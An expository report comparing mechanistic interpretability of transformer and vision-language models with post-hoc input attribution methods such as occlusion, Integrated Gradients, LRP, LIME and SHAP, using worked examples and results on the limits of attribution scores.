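# Mechanistic interpretability of language and vision-language models compared with post-hoc explanation methods

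## What the two families of methods explain

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples it is given. Nobody writes down the rules that the trained network follows, and a large network has billions of weights, so its developers can see that an answer is correct without knowing how the network computed it.

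Post-hoc explanation methods explain individual outputs of a trained model. Most of them score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP are the best known. Mechanistic interpretability studies what the network represents internally and what computations produce its behaviour. Most of this work is now on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and on vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

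Suppose a user shows a model a photograph of a cat on a sofa and asks what animal it is, and the model answers "cat". A post-hoc method might explain the answer with a heat map over the photograph, bright on the head and ears and dark on the sofa. A mechanistic study describes steps inside the model, from the first vectors that carry information about the cat to the point where the word "cat" gets the highest score.

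### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as keeping a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and repeatedly adding to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token and that the model looks up in a table. Each layer then reads from the residual stream and adds something to it.

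A layer has attention heads and an MLP, or feed-forward part. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. It takes the weighted average of the vectors from those positions, transforms it with a learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron measures how well the residual stream matches a learned pattern and produces a single number, its activation. The layer then adds the neuron's output vector, scaled by the activation, to the stream.

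After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if the only candidates were "cat", "dog" and "sofa", with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the exponentials would be about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and the probabilities about 87%, 12% and 2%. The model then chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs again to get the next one.

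Because every part adds its output to the same stream, the final logit is also a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation,

logit("cat") = (starting embedding + all attention head outputs + all MLP outputs) · u("cat"),

where u("cat") is the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to "cat". The logit of 5 might break down into 0.5 from the starting embedding, 3 from the heads and 1.5 from the MLPs. Researchers can score a single head in this way by what it adds to the answer, though the score misses whatever the head contributes indirectly, by changing what later layers read. Scores for internal parts are component attributions. Scores for tokens or pixels are input attributions.

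Many scores of both kinds are computed from the gradient, the rate at which an output changes when one number earlier in the computation changes slightly. If raising one number in an embedding by 0.01 lifts the "cat" logit from 5 to 5.02, the gradient is 2. Ferrando and colleagues treat the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, and turning that into an estimate of importance takes a further step.

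### Two ways to connect pictures and words

Most vision-language models have a visual encoder that turns the picture into vectors, a language model, and some mechanism that connects the two (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). A common kind of encoder cuts the picture into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a vector, and runs a transformer over the sequence of vectors.

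CLIP, a model from OpenAI, matches pictures to texts but does not generate text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the internet. In a batch of N pairs, there are N² ways to match a picture with a text. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. A batch of 32,768 pairs has more than a billion false ones. To classify a picture with CLIP, a user encodes the names of the candidate classes as texts and picks the one closest to the picture. An answer of "cat" means that the picture's vector was closer to the vector for "cat" than to that of any other class on the list.

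Models with the adapter design produce sentences. In LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, a CLIP encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a single learned matrix converts them to the length of word embeddings. The language model receives these visual tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question and processes both in the same layers. Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 captioned pictures, and then trained the matrix and the language model together. The image encoder stayed fixed throughout. A later version, LLaVA 1.5, replaces the matrix with a small MLP and cuts each picture into 576 patches, so the language model processes 586 positions for a picture and a ten-token question.

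### Two answers to the question about the cat

The simplest way to make a heat map for the photograph is to cover one patch at a time and record how far the "cat" logit falls. If covering the cat's head lowers the logit from 5 to 2, the head scores 3; if covering a sofa cushion lowers it from 5 to 4.9, the cushion scores 0.1. The map shows where the evidence for "cat" is, but not what the model does with it.

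Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the gap with a known weakness of CLIP. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the picture as a phone. A heat map that highlights the label gives a user good reason to distrust the answer, but it does not explain why the label outweighed the apple. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook argue that this finding makes the failure easy to explain, and to predict for labels and objects that nobody has tried.

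In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) traced how LLaVA 1.5, which uses the adapter design, names an object. They first replaced some of the visual tokens with an average vector. Replacing the tokens at the object's location and their immediate neighbours, about 33 out of 576, removed the object from the model's description in 72% of the cases where the model had previously named it, compared with 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens. Next, they applied the unembedding to the residual stream at the visual token positions in each layer, as if every layer were the last. In the later layers, this yielded the object's name at some of the positions on the object, on average 24% of them in the best layer for each picture. Finally, they blocked the attention heads from carrying information from the object's region to the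 final position, where the answer appears. Doing this in the first ten layers changed nothing, but doing it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of its normal level.

According to this account, the visual tokens at the cat's location carry the information that it is a cat, the layers bring that information closer to the word "cat", and attention heads in the middle and later layers copy it to the position where the model answers. The account is incomplete because when Neo and colleagues blocked the direct route from the object's region in all layers at once, the model still reached 67% of its normal performance, so much of the information must travel some other way. They also tested only object naming, mainly in LLaVA-type models.

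Later work has revised the middle step. Neo and colleagues considered the adapter's output uninterpretable where it enters the language model. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that visual tokens are interpretable even there, if one compares them with the vectors of words in context rather than the plain embedding table. The depth at which tokens become interpretable also varies by object. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens on a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward, while tokens on a hat decode to "hat" from the earliest layers.

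The two answers also differ in scope. A heat map concerns one picture and one output. Neo and colleagues drew their overwriting results from a filtered set of 4,318 pictures, and these results describe how the model usually handles objects. Kästner and Crook argue that no number of single-case explanations adds up to such a general description. The intended readers differ too. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe mechanistic work as aimed more at researchers and developers than at the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions.

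### "Post hoc" and "mechanistic"

"Post hoc" is Latin for "after this", so taken literally it covers both families, since both study a model after training. Some surveys use the term this way. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, classify mechanistic interpretability as a post-hoc approach. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, list LIME and SHAP alongside mechanistic tools such as sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned items. They do so because all these tools describe the model through something outside it, which can leave a gap between the explanation and the real computation. They grant that experiments on internal parts narrow the gap, but find the results so fine-grained that they are hard to assemble into an account of the whole model.

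Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, use the term more narrowly, for saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and similar methods, which they contrast with mechanistic work. This report uses the narrower sense from here on. A post-hoc explanation method explains an output of a trained model but isn't meant to describe the model's internal algorithm. The two families differ in whether they are meant to describe that algorithm, not in whether they use the network's internals. For example, computing a gradient involves working backwards through every layer, but a heat map made from gradients still describes the input.

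"Mechanistic" has been used even more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output through its intermediate representations. A broader technical use covers any description of a model's internals. Of the two cultural uses, one covers the work of a particular community and the other covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models. This report uses "mechanistic interpretability" to mean the study of a trained network's internal representations and computations, with the aim of describing how it produces its behaviour. That definition includes methods that only detect information inside a network, but a claim that some part *causes* a behaviour still needs the causal evidence required under the strict use.

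A third option is to build models that are interpretable by design. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts named concepts like "whiskers" and "fur" and then bases its answer on those alone. Gao and colleagues note that this bottleneck often lowers accuracy because it discards whatever the chosen concepts leave out, but they argue that newer designs can remain competitive.

### From image classifiers to generated answers

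Researchers developed saliency maps alongside convolutional image classifiers. These classifiers slide small learned filters over an image and output one score for each label on a fixed list, so researchers could pick the score for "cat" and ask which pixels affected it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that around 2020, machine learning research was mostly about image classification and interpretability research was mostly about saliency. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" during a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. He used it to distinguish the analysis of circuits (groups of connected internal parts that carry out a task) from saliency maps, whose reliability other researchers had begun to doubt.

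Language model researchers had meanwhile been studying the models' internals since at least 2016, using classifiers trained on activations, maps of attention weights and studies of single neurons. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which became their regular meeting. The circuits researchers turned from vision to language in 2021, after several of them had moved to the AI company Anthropic. Many newcomers followed them out of concern about the risks of advanced AI, and published more on blogs and forums than at conferences. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods. But the newcomers had energy and funding, and by 2024 many in the older community had adopted the word "mechanistic" for their own work. Gradient-based attribution, which Olah had meant the term to exclude, came back as a tool for scoring internal components.

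Heat maps became harder to use when models began writing their answers. A classifier produces one score to explain, while a generated answer has a probability for each token, and each probability depends on the tokens before it. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA 1.5 who had made a painting and got a sentence naming Leonardo da Vinci. They then blurred the picture completely and measured the probability of each token in the same sentence. Most of the probabilities hardly changed. The model can predict "was" and "by" from grammar, and it can predict the rest of the name from the first piece of "Leonardo". A heat map for the average token would therefore mostly explain how the model predicts English text, rather than how it uses the picture.

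To address this, Xing and colleagues compute, for each token, the logarithm of its probability with the picture minus the logarithm with the blurred one. A token that falls from 0.80 to 0.02 scores about 3.7, and one that falls from 0.99 to 0.97 scores 0.02. They build the heat map only for tokens that score above a threshold. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) instead makes a map for every token and merges them into one, giving more weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently and that depend strongly on the prompt. Shen lists other obstacles: the relevant region shifts as the answer unfolds, picture and text influence each other at every step, deep networks amplify noise in the scores, and rerunning the model on many altered inputs takes a lot of computation when sequences are long.

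Even a heat map computed for the right tokens can reveal little when the model's answer depends only weakly on the image. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about pictures that CLIP has trouble telling apart, Xing and colleagues found that completely blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA 1.5's answer by less than 30% in a quarter of cases. In their counting examples, the heat map sometimes covered the right objects when the model gave the wrong number, and sometimes covered other parts of the picture when the number was correct.

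## How input attribution methods compute their scores

Input attribution methods often give different scores for the same output. They already disagree about a model that only multiplies two numbers:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and it falls to 0 if either number becomes 0. Most methods also need a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. The baseline here is (0, 0).

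### Occlusion and gradients

Covering the cat photograph one patch at a time was an example of occlusion. The general formula is

score of xᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ at its baseline value)

Occlusion sets x₁ to 0, which lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x₁ scores 1. x₂ scores 1 in the same way. The scores sum to 2, although the output is only 1. Occlusion requires only the model's outputs, so it works even when the weights are secret. The baseline is often a grey patch for images and can be a masked token for text.

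The plain gradient method uses the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, as the score. For the product, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂ and vice versa, so both scores at (1, 1) are again 1. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all inputs at once, but it requires access to the weights. Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, also accounts for the size of each input. The scores at (1, 1) stay the same, but at (2, 3) the gradients are 3 and 2, while gradient times input gives 6 and 6. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input.

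The gradient can be zero even for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient gives x a score of 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1.

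Grad-CAM applies gradients to a late layer of a convolutional network instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it because maps made from pixel gradients show fine detail but look nearly the same whichever class the user wants to explain. Each filter k in the chosen layer produces an activation map Aᵏ, a small grid of numbers that record how strongly the filter responded at each place in the picture. For a class with logit y, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all Z positions of each map, adds up the maps with these averages as weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

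αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ)

Suppose the grid has only two positions, one on the cat and one on the sofa. A filter for fur has activations 2 and 0 and an average gradient of 0.5. A filter for fabric has activations 0 and 3 and an average gradient of −0.2. The totals are 1 on the cat and −0.6 on the sofa, and Grad-CAM sets negative totals to 0, so the heat map shows 1 and 0. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, but they closely resembled the team's occlusion maps and took far less computation. Grad-CAM can't be applied to x₁ · x₂, which has no layer of activation maps.

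### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α and averages 0.5 along the line. Each input therefore scores 0.5, and the scores sum to the output. The method also handles the flat function above. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the score is 2 · 0.5 = 1.

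Software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. With 20 points on the line, the average of 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1 is 0.525, so the scores for the product sum to 1.05 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error below 5%, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the sum and add points if the error is too large.

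The user also has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, all-zero embeddings. The choice can change the result completely. From the baseline (0, 1), for example, x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0, because x₂ doesn't change along the path.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backwards through the network. In a linear layer, each neuron's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write the rule as

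Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, zᵢⱼ is input i's activation times the weight connecting it to j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, they receive relevances of about 6 and 2. The total relevance stays almost the same from layer to layer, so the input scores sum to roughly the output.

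Multiplication needs another rule, because neither factor contributes a separate amount. A common choice is to give each factor half, so x₁ and x₂ each get 0.5 for x₁ · x₂. LRP has no explicit baseline, but *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes it as a comparison with a network in which every activation is zero. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass.

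LRP requires a rule for every type of operation in the network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes this easier by running LRP on the graph of operations that deep learning software already records for computing gradients, so the rules apply to basic operations rather than to a particular model's layers.

### LIME

LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates the model near one input with a simple linear model and uses the linear model's weights as scores. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then switches off random sets of parts, for example by turning patches grey, and runs the model on each altered input. Each altered input corresponds to a list z of ones and zeros, with a one for every part that is still present. Finally, LIME looks for the linear model g that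 minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives more weight to altered inputs at a small distance D from the original. The user sets the width σ. To keep the explanation short, LIME also limits the number of parts with non-zero weights.

For x₁ · x₂ there are only four cases: both inputs on, only x₁ on, only x₂ on, and both off. The outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0. If all four cases count equally, the best fit is

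g(z) = −0.25 + 0.5·z₁ + 0.5·z₂

This gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5, but misses the true output by 0.25 in every case. The formula in the original paper has no intercept, and without one both scores would be 1/3. With an intercept, if the kernel leaves out the case where both inputs are off, the fit passes exactly through the other three and gives scores of 1 and 1, the same as occlusion.

LIME uses only the model's outputs, but it needs many of them. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest (a collection of decision trees) in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining how Google's Inception network classified an image took about ten minutes on 2016 hardware. They also point out that the way the input is divided into parts limits what LIME can explain. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", greying out patches of the image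 cannot show that the colour tone is responsible.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In attribution, the players are the parts of the input and the payoff is the model's output. With M parts, the score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that doesn't contain i, and f(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present. The result equals the average increase in the output when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts one by one. For x₁ · x₂, x₁ adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so it averages 0.5, and the same is true of x₂.

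The Shapley formula does not define what it means for an input to be absent. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version, averages the model's output over the possible values of the missing inputs, given the ones that are present. Suppose a model outputs x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is 0.25 when neither input is known, 0.5 when one is known to be 1, and 1 when both are. Learning that an input is 1 therefore raises the average by 0.25 if it is learned first and by 0.5 if it is learned second, so each input scores the mean of the two, 0.375. The scores sum to 0.75, the difference between the actual output and the average output. In practice, users often draw the missing values as if all inputs were independent, which can produce combinations that never occur in real data.

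Exact Shapley values require the output for all 2ᴹ sets of parts, more than a million for M = 20. Kernel SHAP estimates them with the same kind of linear fit as LIME, but with the weights

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ]

where |z| is the number of parts present and C(M, |z|) is the number of ways to choose that many. The weight is infinite when all parts are present or all are absent, so the linear model has to match the real one in both cases. For x₁ · x₂, this forces the intercept to 0 and the weights to sum to 1, and the best fit is 0.5 and 0.5. Lundberg and Lee found that this approach needs fewer runs of the model than sampling each score separately. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also covers faster estimates for particular kinds of model, such as linear models and deep networks.

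### Why the scores differ

| Method | Needs | Baseline | Cost | Scores for x₁ · x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | outputs | replacement value | one run per part | 1, 1 |
| Gradient | gradients | none | one forward and one backward pass | 1, 1 |
| Gradient times input | gradients | zero, implicitly | one forward and one backward pass | 1, 1 |
| Grad-CAM | activations and gradients of one layer | none | one forward and part of a backward pass | does not apply |
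| Integrated Gradients | gradients | the user's choice | usually 20 to 300 gradient computations | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LRP | activations, weights and a rule for each operation | zero, implicitly | one forward and one backward pass | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LIME | outputs | replacement value | often thousands of runs | 0.5, 0.5 with equal weights |
| SHAP | outputs | average over data, or a fixed input | up to 2ᴹ runs, usually a sample | 0.5, 0.5 from (0, 0) |

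The product has only a joint effect, since neither input affects the output without the other. Occlusion removes one input while the other is present, which reduces the output to zero, so it credits each input with the full joint effect. Shapley values average an input's effect when the other is present with its effect when the other is absent, so they split the joint effect between the two. For a model without joint effects, such as 3x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 1), every applicable method in the table gives 3 and 2.

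Integrated Gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the full score of 1 because x₁ is always the smaller number on the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 0.5 because the output stays at 0 until both inputs change from their baseline values to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

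Researchers often justify a method by the axioms it satisfies. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

If the baseline is a distribution of inputs, as in SHAP, the average output over that distribution replaces f(x′). Occlusion and gradient times input fail this test on the product, where the difference is 1 but each method's scores sum to 2.

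Sundararajan and colleagues define linearity to mean that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. For example, Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 and 0.5 for x₁ · x₂, and 1 and 0 for the model that returns x₁. For x₁ · x₂ + 2x₁, it must therefore give 2.5 and 0.5, which sum to the output of 3. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) use linearity to mean instead that when a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, each input's score is the one it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness and both versions of linearity, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model.

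### Linear fits over different neighbourhoods

LIME and Kernel SHAP explicitly fit a linear model. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that six other methods do so implicitly: occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous inputs. All eight methods' scores are the weights of a linear model that minimises an average error over a neighbourhood, a set of altered versions of the input.

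*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) summarises how the neighbourhoods differ. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, and the plain gradient is the limit as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1, while gradient times input uses only factors very close to 1. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion switch parts of the input on and off, and weight the combinations differently. The methods also measure error differently. The gradient methods match the model's slopes, LIME and Kernel SHAP match its outputs, and occlusion matches the changes in its outputs.

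On this view, two methods can disagree about the product and each be right about its own neighbourhood. The gradient at (1, 1) gives the linear model x₁ + x₂ − 1. At (1.1, 1.1) this model predicts 1.2, close to the true 1.21, but at (0, 0) it predicts −1 instead of 0. LIME's equal-weight fit is off by only 0.25 at (0, 0) but predicts 0.85 at (1.1, 1.1). Han and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off: however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the best linear model's largest error over all inputs.

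Which attribution method performs best can depend on how researchers test it. Han and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the inputs that each method ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. When they set those inputs to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

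This account does not cover LRP or Grad-CAM. LRP is excluded because it can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

### Attribution in text transformers

In a transformer, gradient methods score each number in a token's embedding, and users add these up to get one score per token. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients this way to a network that predicted what type of answer a question called for. The words "how many" favored a numeric answer, as expected, but the name "charles" favored a yes-or-no answer, apparently because the network had learned an accidental pattern.

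Transformers also offer attention weights, which look like ready-made scores, but the weights in a late layer refer to positions that have already mixed information from several tokens. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, traces the weights back to the input by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers:

Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾ · Ã⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

Rollout starts from the identity matrix, in which each token depends only on itself. Suppose that in the first layer, position 2 gives a weight of 0.6 to token 1 and 0.4 to itself, and position 1 gives all its weight to itself. In the second layer, position 2 gives each position a weight of 0.5. Token 1's share at position 2 is then 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.8, and token 2's share is 0.2. Rollout takes little compute, but it leaves out the vectors that the attention heads move and everything the MLPs do.

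LRP can include these parts. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to the transformer to score attention heads, so it did not propagate relevance all the way back to the input tokens. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early versions for transformers also skipped the MLPs.

The main difficulty is that an attention head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input: the attention weights and the value vectors (the information that the head moves). CP-LRP (2022) treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP (2024) splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values. It then uses a linear approximation of the softmax to pass the weights' half back to the vectors that determined the weights.

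You et al. compared these methods with occlusion, which they call leave-one-out. They used BERT, a small language model from 2018, after training it further to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each review, they calculated the correlation between a method's scores and the drop in the logit when they masked each token in turn. On single sentences, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.08 for attention rollout and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. On full-length reviews, it was only about 0.25 for both LRP versions and near zero for the other two methods.

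These correlations measure agreement with occlusion, which itself misses the joint effects of several tokens. In a second test, You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the difference between the resulting outputs. On full-length reviews, occlusion scored 3.1, AttnLRP 6.4 and CP-LRP 6.8. Occlusion probably scored lower because many words in a long review express the same opinion, so removing any one of them changes the output little.

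### Long prompts and long answers

Suppose a language model reads a 10,000-token report and writes a 200-token answer. Scoring every input token by occlusion takes 10,000 extra runs, though each run gives new probabilities for all 200 answer tokens. A backward pass covers all 10,000 input tokens but explains only one output number, so separate scores for each answer token take 200 backward passes with LRP or gradient times input, and 20,000 with Integrated Gradients at 100 points per answer token.

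Scoring passages rather than tokens saves computation. With 20 passages, occlusion needs 20 extra runs, and Shapley values become practical to estimate by sampling, since 50 random orders take about 1,000 runs. Shapley values are useful for long texts because these repeat information. If two passages both contain the answer and either one is enough, removing one changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of 0, while Shapley values give each half the credit. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev et al., 2025) includes SHAP among the ways to explain a language model's individual outputs, alongside explanations that the model writes itself.

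*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, a method that does part of the computation in advance. It learns how to combine the attention weights of different heads to predict the effect of removing a given part of the text. AT2 can give a low weight to a head whose attention is a poor predictor of this effect, whereas attention rollout cannot learn which heads matter. AT2 matches the quality of earlier methods that need much more computation, and it can also score the steps of a model's own written reasoning.

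LRP now takes little enough compute to use on large language models too. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses a modified form of gradient times input that computes LRP scores for all input embeddings and all hidden states (the vectors between layers) in one backward pass. Tracing how relevance flows from one hidden state to another takes more compute, because each hidden state needs its own backward pass. The method runs these passes in batches and drops hidden states whose relevance falls below a threshold.

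## What can be inferred from an input attribution

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications, and an attribution method gives one applicant's income a high positive score. The applicant's adviser may reason as follows:

1. Income has a high score.
2. So the model relies on income in this case.
3. So changing the income would change the output, and raising it would raise the output.

People also draw conclusions from low attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials in which researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

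The score in step 1 depends on the method and the baseline as well as the model, as the scores for x₁ · x₂ showed.

The scores of a complete attribution method sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Step 2 therefore holds only in the sense that a high score means the method assigned the input a large share of that difference. If there is only one input, it receives the whole difference.

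Step 3 is about what happens near the input's current value, which a comparison with a distant baseline may not reveal. Take two models with one input and a baseline of 0:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. But raising x to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.77, because g peaks at x = 2/3 and then falls. Low scores can mislead in the same way. The function x − x² is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so x scores 0, yet raising x from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output to −0.11.

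### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues show how general this problem is by treating the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output behaves when one input varies by at most δ around its current value and the others stay fixed. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the input, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies some rule to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

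specificity = the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis, over all models for which it is true

sensitivity = the lowest probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, over all models for which the alternative is true

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both. A user who always rejects gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Guessing always gives two numbers that sum to 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on a complete and linear method, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, can do better:

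specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and the usual methods give the right answer for them.

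A one-input example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a model outputs x for all values between 0.8 and 1.2. Its output at the baseline of 0 can still be anything, and the score at x = 1 is the output there minus the baseline output. If the baseline output is −4, the score is 5; if it is 1, the score is 0; if it is 5, the score is −4. The same is true of a model that outputs 2 − x between 0.8 and 1.2. Any score is therefore compatible with an output that rises around x = 1 or one that falls. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because if a model uses only one of them, that input gets the same score as it would alone.

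The plain gradient has no baseline, so this argument does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient has a specificity and sensitivity of 1 for testing whether the output responds to a small enough change in the input, but the guarantee does not extend to larger changes.

The theorem covers the worst possible model, which training may never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study average cases. They prove that, for a range of baselines, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of models of the form axⁿ − x, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution.

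They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone (a sea snail), and three were sets of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then checked whether the attribution scores predicted which direction of change gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, every method came close to random guessing, but these tests concerned single pixels. People usually read heat maps by region, and scores for regions might do better.

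### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a model is sensitive to an input, for example, a user can try random nearby values and check whether any of them changes the output by more than ε. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Then n runs never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real sensitivity with probability

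1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

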